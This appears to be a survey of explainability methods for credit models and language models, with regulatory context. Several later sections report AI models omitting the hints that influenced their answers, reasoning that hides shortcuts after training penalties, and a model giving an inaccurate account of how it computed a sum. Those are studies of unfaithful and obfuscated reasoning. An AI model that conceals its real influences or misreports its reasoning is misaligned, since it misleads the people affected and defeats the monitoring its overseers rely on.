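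Explanations designed around people's decisions have shown larger gains. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), participants had to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text. They were right 50.2% of the time with the text alone, and between 51.2% and 55.2% with five ordinary kinds of explanation. They reached 63.8% with explanations from a language model trained on data about human decisions. Training on decisions simulated by a language model gave only 55.2%, which suggests that simulated users are a poor substitute for real ones. The training rewarded explanations for their effect on people's decisions, so the gain doesn't show that the explanations faithfully described how any model had reached its answer.

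## Explaining one decision and explaining the whole model

In the hotel-review experiment above, participants did better with a rough description of the whole model than with explanations of single classifications. But a global explanation averages over people whom the model may treat differently, so it can be wrong about any one of them. A local explanation avoids this error but may not hold for anyone else.

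*Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines both global and local explanations as simple models that stay close to the black box throughout some region. For a global explanation, the region contains every case on which people intend to use the black box. For a local one, it contains only the cases within a chosen distance of the case being explained. The definitions differ only in the size of the region, so an explanation can also cover a region of intermediate size.

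A refused applicant needs a local explanation, while developers, validators and supervisors mostly need global ones. According to the *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), users often find local explanations more intuitive because they relate directly to the user's own outcome. But reading a few local explanations is a poor way to judge a whole model. *VINE* (2019) points out that someone with 100,000 records would struggle to find a model's faults by running LIME on ten records chosen at random. If a fault affected 5% of cases, there would be about a 60% chance that none of the ten had it.

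### A flat curve that is wrong for everyone

Suppose a lender's score is f = x₁ × x₂, where x₁ is the length of the loan, scaled from −1 for the shortest to 1 for the longest, and x₂ is 1 for homeowners and −1 for tenants. A longer loan raises a homeowner's score and lowers a tenant's by the same amount. Half the applicants are homeowners, and loan lengths are spread evenly over the same range in both groups.

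The partial dependence curve for loan length averages the scores of the two groups. At every length, half the scores are x₁ and half are −x₁, so the average is 0 and the curve is flat. A supervisor who saw only this curve would wrongly conclude that loan length didn't matter, even though changing it would change every applicant's score.

Individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves avoid this problem because each curve shows a single applicant. To draw a tenant's curve, the developer varies the loan length, keeps the tenant's other features fixed and plots the model's score at each length. In this example, every homeowner's curve slopes up and every tenant's slopes down. The partial dependence curve is the average of all the ICE curves.

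*Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) describes two weaknesses of ICE curves. The curves show that a feature's effect differs between applicants, but not which other feature explains the difference. They are also computed by changing one feature while keeping the rest fixed, so if the features are correlated, the model has to score applicants unlike any in its training data. Partial dependence shares the second weakness.

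### Adding up local SHAP values

Developers often build a global picture of a model by averaging local explanations. The survey *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) notes that most local methods allow this, so practitioners can look at the overall pattern before examining single cases.

In the lending example, with all applicants as the baseline, the average score is 0 if only one of the two features is known. Whichever feature is added second therefore contributes all of x₁x₂, and averaging over the two orders gives each feature a SHAP value of x₁x₂/2. For the longest loan, loan length gets +1/2 for a homeowner and −1/2 for a tenant. The average of these values is 0, which is misleading in the same way as the flat curve. The average of their absolute values is 1/2 for both the longest and shortest loans, and 1/4 across all loan lengths.

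Mean absolute SHAP therefore shows that loan length matters, but not that it has opposite effects on the scores of tenants and homeowners. A different model, x₁/2 + x₂/2, gives loan length the same absolute SHAP values, although in that model a longer loan raises everybody's score. A developer could not tell from the two models' feature-importance bar charts which one treated tenants and homeowners differently.

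A SHAP dependence plot keeps more of the information. It has one point per applicant, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. Here the points form a cross, and colouring them by home ownership separates the cross's two lines. Such patterns are harder to see when several features interact.

All these summaries assume that the explained cases represent the population and share one baseline. If a lender compared homeowners only with other homeowners and tenants only with other tenants, the SHAP values for loan length would double, to x₁ for homeowners and −x₁ for tenants.

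### Accumulated local effects

Accumulated local effects (ALE) are an alternative to partial dependence for correlated features. Instead of giving every applicant every loan length, the method makes only small changes to applicants who are already close to that length. It divides the range of lengths into intervals. For the applicants in each interval, it runs the model at the upper and lower ends, keeps their other features fixed, and averages the difference. It then adds up these averages from left to right. In symbols,

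ALE(x) = ∫ E[ ∂f/∂x₁ | x₁ = z ] dz, from the lowest value of x₁ up to x.

In the lending example, ALE is as flat as partial dependence, because each interval contains as many homeowners as tenants. Suppose instead that tenants take only the shorter loans, with x₁ below 0, and homeowners take only the longer ones. Partial dependence stays flat, because it still scores imaginary tenants with long loans. The ALE curve falls by 1 as x₁ goes from −1 to 0, then rises by 1 as x₁ goes from 0 to 1. This V shape matches the scores of real applicants, since f equals |x₁| for all of them.

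However, no applicant's score would follow the V. Its left half comes from tenants and its right half from homeowners, so a tenant's score would keep falling as they asked for longer loans. ALE avoids unrealistic applicants by joining results from different people into one curve, which relies on the assumption that those people are similar enough to combine. It also needs enough cases in each interval, and Herbinger and colleagues found that its results are more sensitive to the number of intervals than partial dependence results are to the number of points on the curve.

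### When people treat a local explanation as a rule

The opposite mistake is to apply one person's explanation to others. A homeowner whose long loan added half a point to their score might advise a tenant to ask for one too, which would lower the tenant's score. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, argue that people routinely use explanations this way. A doctor may use a patient's SHAP values to predict what would happen if a highlighted feature changed, even though changing the feature makes it a different case.

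They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other cases that the explained prediction alone would have allowed. They prove that exact SHAP values are never informative for decision trees of unlimited depth when the features are continuous. An applicant's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and its output for cases that share at least one exact feature value with the applicant. Other real applicants almost certainly share none, so a deep enough tree can give any finite list of them any scores without changing the first applicant's explanation.

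SHAP becomes informative if the recipient knows that the tree's depth is at most some number K. Such a tree has at most 2ᴷ leaves, so it can't fit every combination of scores. But Günther and colleagues stress that being informative is only a minimum requirement, so an explanation that meets it may still be of no use to the applicant.

The negative result also holds for any finite number of explanations, including those used to compute an average SHAP value. Averages can still be informative, because the theorem concerns what an explanation rules out with certainty. If 1,000 randomly chosen homeowners all had positive attributions for long loans, a developer could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of homeowners had negative ones. Günther and colleagues leave this kind of probabilistic argument to future research.

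### How a method finds regions

A regional explanation holds for a defined subgroup, such as tenants. *VINE*, which introduced regional explanations as a category, treats them as exceptions to a global rule. The partial dependence curve applies unless a case belongs to a particular cluster, and VINE finds these clusters by grouping ICE curves. Clusters can be hard to describe in words, so later methods have mostly used decision trees, which define each region by simple conditions on the features. REPID, from 2022, did this for one feature at a time.

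Herbinger and colleagues generalised REPID into a method named GADGET, which can handle several features together. With ICE curves, it works as follows.

1. Draw an ICE curve for every case and subtract the curve's own average. This removes differences in level, such as one applicant scoring higher at every loan length, and leaves only differences in shape.
2. Measure the heterogeneity, which is the sum of squared distances between the curves and their average.
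3. Try dividing the cases in two at every cut-off of every candidate feature. Keep the division that leaves the least heterogeneity in the two groups combined.
4. Repeat within each group until a stopping rule applies.

In the lending example, dividing the applicants by home ownership removes all the heterogeneity within each group. Every homeowner's curve has a slope of 1 and every tenant's has a slope of −1, so each group's partial dependence curve is correct for all its members.

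Herbinger and colleagues tested the method on a neural network trained on 500 simulated cases. One feature had a slope of 3 or −3, depending on whether another feature was above or below zero. The partial dependence curve was nearly flat, but a single split close to zero removed 98% of the heterogeneity.

They also applied GADGET to a model that imitates COMPAS risk scores for violent reoffending, using five features of 3,373 defendants. The global curve showed predicted risk falling with age. GADGET split the data into four regions by age and number of prior crimes, which removed 86% of the heterogeneity. For people with few prior crimes, predicted risk fell steeply and was low after the age of 32, but for those with more than four it fell only slowly. Differences by ethnicity and gender looked slight on average but were larger among older defendants with many prior crimes and younger ones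 with few, which would matter to a supervisor checking for discrimination. These findings apply only to the imitation, because the researchers had no access to COMPAS itself.

The choice of local method affects which regions GADGET finds. SHAP divides an interaction among the features involved, so each feature in a three-way interaction receives only a third of it. In a simulation with five true regions, GADGET found a median of five with ICE curves but only two with SHAP values computed once for the whole population. Recomputing the SHAP values within each new region raised the median to five but took more computation.

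### When to stop splitting

Herbinger and colleagues prove that enough splits will remove all the heterogeneity, provided the features considered for splitting include every feature involved in the interactions. Because that could produce too many regions to read, they suggest limiting the depth to 3 to 6 splits and splitting again only if the new split removes at least 10% to 25% as much heterogeneity as the previous one. A user can also stop once the splits have removed a chosen share of the total heterogeneity.

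*GRANITE*, which treats the earlier regional methods as special cases of one framework, also adds a penalty for each region. After growing the tree, it works backwards and removes any split that didn't reduce disagreement between explanations enough to justify the penalty.

A tree of depth 3 has up to 8 regions, and a tree of depth 6 has up to 64. With 20 features and one curve for each feature in each region, 64 regions would need 1,280 curves. A developer with 6,400 cases would also have only 100 per region on average, so some of the apparent differences between regions would be noise.

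Correlated features can cause false splits too. In another simulation by Herbinger and colleagues, x₁ and x₂ interacted, x₃ was correlated with x₂, and x₄ had no effect. GADGET split on x₃ as well, and sometimes on x₄. To prevent this, the researchers first shuffle the outcomes, retrain the model and measure how much heterogeneity appears by chance. GADGET then considers splitting only on features with clearly more heterogeneity than that. The filter removed x₃ and x₄ here, but it can fail when a correlated feature is easier for the model to use than the true one.

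### Local explanations that include other regions

Regions also matter for explanations of single decisions. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) study models that use different formulas in different regions. One of their models outputs x₁ + x₂ when x₆ is at most 0, and x₃ + x₄ otherwise. Its features are independent and uniformly distributed from −1 to 1.

For a case with x₆ below 0, changing x₃ has no effect on the output. But SHAP also includes the orders in which x₃ is added before x₆, when either formula could still apply, so x₃ gets an attribution of x₃/4, while x₁, which the model does use, gets 3x₁/4. If x₁ is 0.2 and x₃ is 0.9, x₃ gets 0.225 and x₁ gets 0.15, even though the model doesn't use x₃ in this case. This resembles the earlier bank example, where savings received part of the attribution for an existing customer's score. Amoukou and Brunel prove that the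 problem can occur in any model made of linear pieces on box-shaped regions, even when the SHAP values are calculated exactly and the features are independent. They show the problem for LIME only by simulation.

They propose a method named R-LOCO. For each feature, it trains a model without that feature and records how much worse the prediction becomes for each case. A clustering algorithm then groups cases with similar losses across the features, and each case gets its group's average losses as its explanation. If a group lies entirely within one region, the attributions of the features that don't define the regions depend only on that region's formula.

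The table gives the share of locally used features that each method ranked at the top in three simulated models. LOCO is the global version of R-LOCO, with a single average for all cases.

| Method | Two linear formulas | Two nonlinear formulas | Formulas with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| LOCO | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |
| Shapley values | 41% | 30% | 44% |

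The Shapley figure for the first model, 41%, is lower than the theorem implies. The researchers left x₆ out of the scoring. If they had ranked the other five features by the absolute values in the formula, Shapley values should have found about 80% of the features in use, compared with 40% for random guessing. Something else in the experiment probably contributed to the low figure, so the proof is stronger evidence that the problem exists than the table is of how large it is.

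R-LOCO would fail on the lending example. If it leaves out either loan length or home ownership, the best prediction is 0, so the squared error rises by x₁² for tenants and homeowners alike. Their lists are therefore identical, and the clustering can't separate the two groups. Amoukou and Brunel acknowledge an equivalent case and suggest adding the signed change in the prediction to each list. R-LOCO's attributions also measure only how much a feature improves prediction, so a refused tenant would not learn whether loan length had counted for or against them.

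Another remedy is to compute SHAP with a baseline drawn only from the applicant's region. In the model with two formulas, x₃ then gets an attribution of 0 and x₁ gets one equal to its full value. The lender has to find the region first and tell the applicant which group the baseline came from.

### Is the trade-off a law?

In the lending example, the conflict between local and global explanations comes entirely from using one region instead of two. Few models can be divided into regions this cleanly. If x₂ were a continuous feature, spread evenly from −1 to 1, each applicant's curve would have a different slope. Dividing x₂ into k equal bands would leave 1/k² of the heterogeneity, which would shrink quickly as k grew but never reach zero.

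The table compares this calculation with *GRANITE*'s measurements on a gradient-boosted model of hourly bicycle rentals. The last column gives the remaining disagreement between ICE and partial dependence curves on test data.

| Regions (maximum for the bicycle model) | x₂ is −1 or 1 | x₂ is continuous | Bicycle rentals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 0% | 25% | 30% |
| 4 | 0% | 6% | 12% |
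| 8 | 0% | 1.6% | 4% |

A global explanation of this model loses information mostly because it uses too few regions. This result may not hold for a credit model with hundreds of features, because the bicycle model had only ten and one of its main interactions was simple, with rentals peaking at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days. *GRANITE* also works best when effects change abruptly between groups, and may need many regions when they change smoothly.

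No fixed number of regions is enough for every model, because a model can always be complicated enough to vary more within a region than a simple explanation can capture. As the regions become smaller, they approach single cases, and the global explanation turns into a long list of local ones.

However, global explanations aren't always harder to compute. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) studies sets of features that are sufficient to determine a prediction, which were also the basis of the earlier objections to Shapley values. When the possible cases are those in a data set, an algorithm can efficiently find a set of features that works for all of them and from which no feature can be dropped. Finding such a set for one prediction is NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles. But the global set can be less useful to an individual. In the bank example, customer status alone determines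 an existing customer's score, but a set that works for everybody must also include savings.

Developers can also reduce the number of regions by making each explanation more complicated. A single chart of loan length against x₂ would describe the continuous version of the lending model exactly, with no regions. On the bicycle data, *GRANITE* needed only a split between working days and other days once it allowed hour and temperature to have a joint effect. Such charts become hard to read beyond two features, so a model with interactions among many features needs either more regions or explanations that fewer people can follow.

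## Explanations of language models

A large language model is an extreme case of a model with many interactions, because the effect of nearly every word depends on the words around it. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its output one token at a time. A lender might use a language model to assess a written application, or to turn a credit model's SHAP values into sentences.

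Some of the earlier proofs apply to language models more directly than others. The counterexamples in which an irrelevant feature gets the largest Shapley value use on/off features, and a word is likewise either present or absent. The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues requires a feature with a continuous range of values, so it doesn't directly cover words. Language models also raise new problems, and unlike a credit model, they can write their own explanations.

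### Words as features

Exact Shapley values require the model's output for every possible set of features. The table gives the number of runs needed with a single baseline and the time they would take at 100 runs per second. The last column is for a simpler check that removes one feature at a time.

| Features | Number | Runs for exact Shapley values | Time | Runs to remove each one once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
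| Paragraphs of an application | 12 | 4,096 | 41 seconds | 13 |
| Tokens in one sentence | 30 | 1.07 billion | 124 days | 31 |
| Tokens in the whole application | 1,000 | about 10³⁰¹ | impossible | 1,001 |

Sampling avoids most of this computation but makes the results vary randomly between runs. Treating each paragraph as one feature makes the exact calculation possible, but the applicant then can't tell which statement in a paragraph affected the result. *Can News Predict the Market?* (2026) notes that LIME and SHAP explanations are also hard to interpret when a prediction draws on a collection of articles. It recommends explaining such predictions at several levels, from single tokens to whole articles.

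A missing word also has no natural baseline. A lender can replace a missing income with the average income, but there is no average word. The software can delete the word, replace it with a placeholder or have another language model fill the gap, and these choices can give different attributions.

Suppose an application contains the phrase "has never missed a payment", and the model gives the application a score of 80. Deleting "never" lowers the score to 20. Deleting "missed" leaves an ungrammatical phrase and lowers the score to 50, and deleting both words also gives 50. "Never" adds 0 if it is restored first and 60 if it is restored second, so its Shapley value is the average, 30. "Missed" adds −30 or 30, so its value is 0. The explanation would attribute the whole increase to "never", although the two words raise the score only when both are present.

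SHAP and LIME also require a numerical output. If the model answers "approve" or "refuse" immediately, its developers can read the probability of each word from a single run. If it first writes several pages of reasoning, which can differ each time, the lender has to run it repeatedly and count the refusals. Suppose removing a paragraph changes a refusal rate of about 50% by five percentage points. The lender needs about 800 runs with the paragraph and 800 without it for that difference to be twice its standard error.

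Attribution is more practical when the input is a table written out as text, because each column can be a feature. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) applied SHAP to four open-source language models on three yes-or-no financial tasks of this kind. Overall, the models' own explanations did not match their SHAP values, so one can't substitute for the other. The mismatch doesn't show which was wrong, since SHAP can also assign importance to features that made no difference.

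### A position paper on financial AI

Guo, Wu and Yiu, in *Current XAI Methods Cannot Satisfy Financial AI Explainability Requirements*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argue that language models in finance can't meet regulators' demands for explanations. They want either fundamental advances in interpretability or limits on deployment that match what current methods can do. Their evidence includes four technical points:

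- The cost of exact SHAP doubles with each extra token.
- LIME's rankings vary significantly when it explains the same input repeatedly.
- Only 1 of 426 biased outputs explicitly mentioned the biasing feature in its explanation.
- Models that had learned to exploit flaws in their scoring mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

The first point is weaker than it looks. Each feature added to a credit model also doubles the computation needed for exact Shapley values, yet SHAP tools beat the benchmarks on the FinRegLab models with 652 features. LIME's results vary less with more samples, though each sample requires another run of the language model. The third figure matches a 2023 count by Turpin and colleagues for GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. Newer models have mentioned such influences much more often in some tests.

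Guo and colleagues also point out that 72% of UK financial firms use AI and that Americans owe more than $5 trillion in consumer credit. Neither figure measures how many lending decisions involve a language model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that most AI applications in finance are meant to improve internal productivity, and that firms seem cautious about critical uses, especially those involving customers.

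The position paper considers six counterarguments, including hybrid systems and regulation based on outcomes. In one possible hybrid, a language model would extract an applicant's income and debts from documents, and an inherently interpretable model would make the lending decision. The lender could then explain the decision exactly and check the extracted figures against the documents.

Others think the standard should be lower or different. Debevoise's *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), a law firm's article that predates the conference, argues that human decisions are also largely unknowable, and that most decisions by generative AI can already be explained about as well as human ones. A loan officer's stated reasons can be rationalisations, but a lender can rerun a model with one fact changed, which it can't do with an officer. The lender therefore has less excuse for relying on the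 model's own account. According to *Former regulator urges new approach to AI explainability*, Michael Hsu, a former acting US comptroller of the currency, wants banks and regulators to focus more on decisions and less on academic analysis of the model.

### Reasoning before an answer and justification after it

Many language models write step-by-step reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning can affect the answer because each new token depends on the tokens before it. If a user asks the model to justify its answer afterwards, the justification cannot have affected that answer. It is a kind of post-hoc explanation written by the model itself, and it is not guaranteed to describe the computation that produced the answer.

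Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can also be a rationalisation. One test is to cut the reasoning short or insert mistakes, then see whether the answer changes. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, cites work by Lanham and colleagues in which models could still answer correctly after such disruption. Young also cites Boppana and colleagues, who measured activity inside models and found that the models often settled on an answer early but kept writing reasoning.

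*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes another fault, in which a model makes a mistake in a written step and later corrects it without writing down the correction. For example, a model might write that £3,000 a month is £26,000 a year, then correctly approve a loan that requires a yearly income of £36,000. The written steps would not explain that decision.

Lenders can also ask a language model to put another model's explanation into words. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk Models?* (2026) tests whether language models can preserve a feature ranking they are given and whether they can infer one themselves. It concludes that they are best used to narrate rankings from an auditable method, not to replace it. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) warns that even these narratives may be plausible without being faithful to the model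 being explained. A lender can at least check the narrative against the SHAP values, but this does not correct any fault in the values themselves.

### How often reasoning omits an influence

Researchers usually test written reasoning by planting a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had influenced the model's answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

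In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) extended this test to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints. All the hints for a question pointed to the same wrong option. Young counted a hint as influential if the model changed its answer to that option. The five hints that added text were influential 10,276 times.

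Claude Sonnet 4 classified the reasoning as relying on the hint in 69.7% of cases overall. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained only about 7% of the variation between models.

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compared this judge with a two-stage method on the same answers. The method searched the reasoning for telltale phrases, then had three other language models vote on the cases without a match.

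| Hint | Changed answers | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by two-stage method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the question contain this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading software expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
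| Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The results of the two-stage method and Claude Sonnet 4 differed most for the professor's hint. In 883 cases only the two-stage method counted the hint as acknowledged, and in two cases only Claude Sonnet 4 did. Mentioning a hint is easier than stating that the answer depended on it. A refusal that mentions an applicant's neighbourhood in passing but gives income as the reason would turn up in a search for "neighbourhood", but it would mislead the applicant if the neighbourhood was the real reason.

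The choice of judge can also change which model ranks highest. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the two-stage method but seventh when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge. DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8% and 74.8% respectively, both far above the 39% reported in 2025. Young suggests that the difference from the earlier study comes from more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

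Some answers may have changed for reasons unrelated to the hint. The sixth hint added no text and only moved the wrong option to the top of the list, but answers switched to that option 186 times. If the same number of switches happened by chance in the test that mentioned an earlier conversation, and Claude Sonnet 4 found no reliance on the hint in any of them, the rate for the remaining cases would be about 50% instead of 35.5%. The same correction would raise the rate for the stolen answer key only from 79.4% to 84%.

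Users who see only the final answer get much less information than those who also see the reasoning. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young searched for hint-related keywords in 10,506 cases where a model had chosen the answer suggested by a hint. The keywords appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both the reasoning and the answer in 32.4%, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%.

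These figures don't show that the models were hiding anything. Their instructions were to select exactly one option, so there was little need for a short answer to mention a hint. Some keywords, such as "source", "evaluation" and "consistent", are ordinary words that could appear by chance in thousands of tokens of reasoning. Reasoning that omits some influences can still help a developer look for faults, and Young cites the evaluation organisation METR in support of this.

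Tests that use misleading hints may also make written reasoning look more complete than it is. *Lie to Me* cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A lender's model would often rely on information that helps predict default, and it may be least likely to mention information of that kind.

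A lender can run a similar test by changing one fact in an application, such as the neighbourhood. If the decision reliably changes but the model's stated reasoning never mentions the neighbourhood, the reasoning is incomplete. If the decision doesn't change, the reasoning may still omit other facts that affect the decision.

### Training that penalises the explanation

Evidence from Google suggests that if a lender penalised its model for citing neighbourhoods, the model could stop mentioning them while still being influenced by them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

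The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, according to a passage from Google's safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026). Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26% during training, while words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's view that the penalty caused the decline, though one small run is not enough to estimate how large the effect would be elsewhere.

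Penalising only a model's final output may still make its written reasoning less informative. *Optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT* reports toy experiments in which penalising mentions of a form of cheating in the output also removed them from the reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that written reasoning will become less useful for monitoring as models grow more capable.

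### Methods that look inside the network

Researchers can also try to explain an answer without relying on what the model writes. The 2025 survey *Explainability of Large Language Models* distinguishes local explanations from mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computation inside the network.

One common tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds the language model's internal activity from a large dictionary of patterns, using only a few at a time. Researchers usually call these patterns "features", although they are not input variables. A standard version minimises

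‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|,

where x is the original activity, x̂ is the rebuilt version, zⱼ is the strength of pattern j, and λ controls how strongly training favours using few patterns. Researchers then label each pattern by looking at the text that activates it, such as mentions of debt.

An attribution graph links such patterns into a chain from the input words to the output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. The model answered correctly, but when asked how it had found the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one, which was not the method it had used. The researchers reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

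Repeating the analysis with the same model, dictionary, prompt and settings should give essentially the same graph, because the calculation needs no random sampling, but retraining the dictionary can change the graph. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same language model and data with different random seeds. For one dictionary of about 131,000 patterns, trained on part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of them were shared across seeds.

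This is a version of the Rashomon effect. One dictionary might have separate patterns for "late payment" and "mortgage", while another has a single pattern for "late mortgage payment". Both could rebuild the same activity well, but they would explain the same refusal differently, even though the language model had not changed.

How much retrained dictionaries disagree depends on their design and on the measure used. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025), Xiangchen Song and colleagues matched patterns across retrained dictionaries and reached an average similarity of 0.80, where 1 means identical. They argue that suitable design choices can make dictionaries much more consistent. However, an average of 0.80 could still include many poor matches, for example if 70% of patterns matched at 0.95 and the other 30% at 0.45.

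Using the same dictionary each time would make the explanations repeatable, but, like fixing LIME's random seed, it wouldn't make them more accurate. A stronger check is to suppress a pattern inside the language model and run the model again. If suppressing the "late mortgage payment" pattern turns a refusal into an approval, the pattern affected the decision, even if another dictionary would have split it into two patterns.

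## What supervisors and the law require, and why they name no tool

A lender that uses a black-box model has to satisfy two kinds of rules about explanations. Bank and insurance supervisors expect a firm to understand its models well enough to control them. This is part of model risk management, which covers how a firm develops, validates and monitors its models. Credit and data-protection laws give a refused applicant the right to know why. The main US and EU rules let the firm choose its method and don't require LIME, SHAP or any other tool.

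### What supervisors expect

Bank supervisors worried about opaque models before modern machine learning. In 2001, the Basel Committee, which sets global banking standards, was first considering letting banks use their own models to calculate capital for credit risk. It warned that a "black box" the staff didn't understand would give no confidence in the results. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues quote this warning in their 2025 review of model risk rules in Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States.

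Only a couple of those documents mentioned explainability, but many others implied it. For example, they expected independent validators to judge whether a model was conceptually sound, and many expected senior managers to understand models well enough to challenge them. The rules are strictest for the riskiest models, and complexity raises a model's risk rating, so supervisors demand the most understanding of models that are hard to understand.

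In the 2024 British survey, half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used because it came from third parties. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates treats a third-party model as unfit for use if the firm doesn't fully understand it, whereas Japan's Financial Services Agency accepts validation based on the best information available.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list five limitations of explanation techniques that supervisors should know about:

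- Inaccuracy: an explanation may not match how the model actually reached its decision.
- Instability: a small change in the input can produce a very different explanation.
- Inability to generalise: an explanation may not hold for a wider population.
- No ground truth: there is no universally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete.
- Misleading interpretations: a wrong explanation can look plausible.

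For these points they cite research from 2018 to 2022. Later experiments support them, but a validator would need finer distinctions. "Instability", for instance, could mean either sampling noise or a faithful response to a sharp change in the model's output.

Because one method may not be fully informative, they suggest that supervisors might require several methods to serve different audiences. This works if the firm decides in advance which question each method will answer, for example by using a counterfactual for the applicant and regional curves for the validator. If the firm runs several methods and then picks one, it has more freedom to choose a convenient answer.

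Their most debatable proposal is a limited waiver. A supervisor could allow a complex model that falls slightly short of the explainability standard if it clearly and significantly outperforms simpler ones. The supervisor would also consider how risky the use was. In return, the firm would accept safeguards such as frequent stability tests, closer monitoring, human oversight, and automatic circuit breakers that stop the model in extreme conditions. The firm might also have to be ready to withdraw the model quickly.

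They would be stricter about models that calculate a bank's required capital. The Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo has already used machine learning for this. One option is to allow complex models only for certain types of risk. Another is a higher output floor, which limits how far a bank's own model can reduce its capital requirement. Under Basel III, the bank's risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of the figure from the standard formulas. A floor of 85% for complex models would reduce how much a bank could gain from a model that underestimated risk.

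These safeguards mostly test a model's outputs. A model that refuses the same applicants every time will pass a stability test even if nobody can explain the refusals. A waiver could therefore address a supervisor's worry about losses, but it wouldn't release the lender from a law that entitles applicants to reasons.

### The insurance supervisors' option

The International Association of Insurance Supervisors came closer to naming a tool in a July 2025 paper, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise. Under one option, an insurer could deploy a complex system if it also deploys explanation tools "such as Shapley values or LIME" and recognises their limitations. Other options include using only simple models, or using complex ones just to challenge and refine traditional models. The paper suggests considering a simpler model where the risks are high or the explanation tools are limited.

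It also gives an example of how an insurer might use SHAP to explain a price to a customer. The explanation attributes 40% of the impact to driving history, 30% to vehicle type and 20% to location, but leaves out the direction of each effect. Suppose that, compared with the average premium, driving history adds £80, vehicle type takes off £60, location adds £40 and everything else adds £20. The absolute values sum to £200, which gives the percentages in the example. The customer would probably conclude that the vehicle had raised the price, when it had lowered the price by £60. The percentages also omit the baseline, so the customer can't tell whose premium the insurer compared with theirs.

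### New guidance in the United States and Singapore

On 17 April 2026, the three federal banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, with a shorter document, SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* mentions interpretability once, in a passage on checking whether a model is conceptually sound. It says that evaluating the theory may be important for some models, while "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for others. A bank could therefore follow this guidance by comparing its black box with a simpler model, without using an explanation tool.

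The SR 26-2 guidance isn't binding. The agencies won't criticise a bank just for departing from it, though they can still act on violations of law or unsafe practices. They expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They exclude generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", and leave each bank to decide what controls such systems need. The guidance therefore gives no specific advice on how a bank should explain a language model it uses to assess loan applications.

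The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also rescinded its handbook booklet on model risk management, according to its 2026 bulletin *Model Risk Management*. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues had cited the booklet's 2021 edition as an example of a specific expectation, that a bank should decide whether a model's explainability was appropriate for its use. US guidance now contains less about explainability than it did when they wrote. In the bulletin, the OCC announced that the agencies would soon ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

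The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank, issued its final guidelines on AI risk management on 7 October 2026 after a public consultation (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*). Unlike SR 26-2, they cover all forms of AI. According to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks regulation, the requirements on oversight and risk management systems apply from October 2027, and those on controls over a system's life cycle apply from October 2028.

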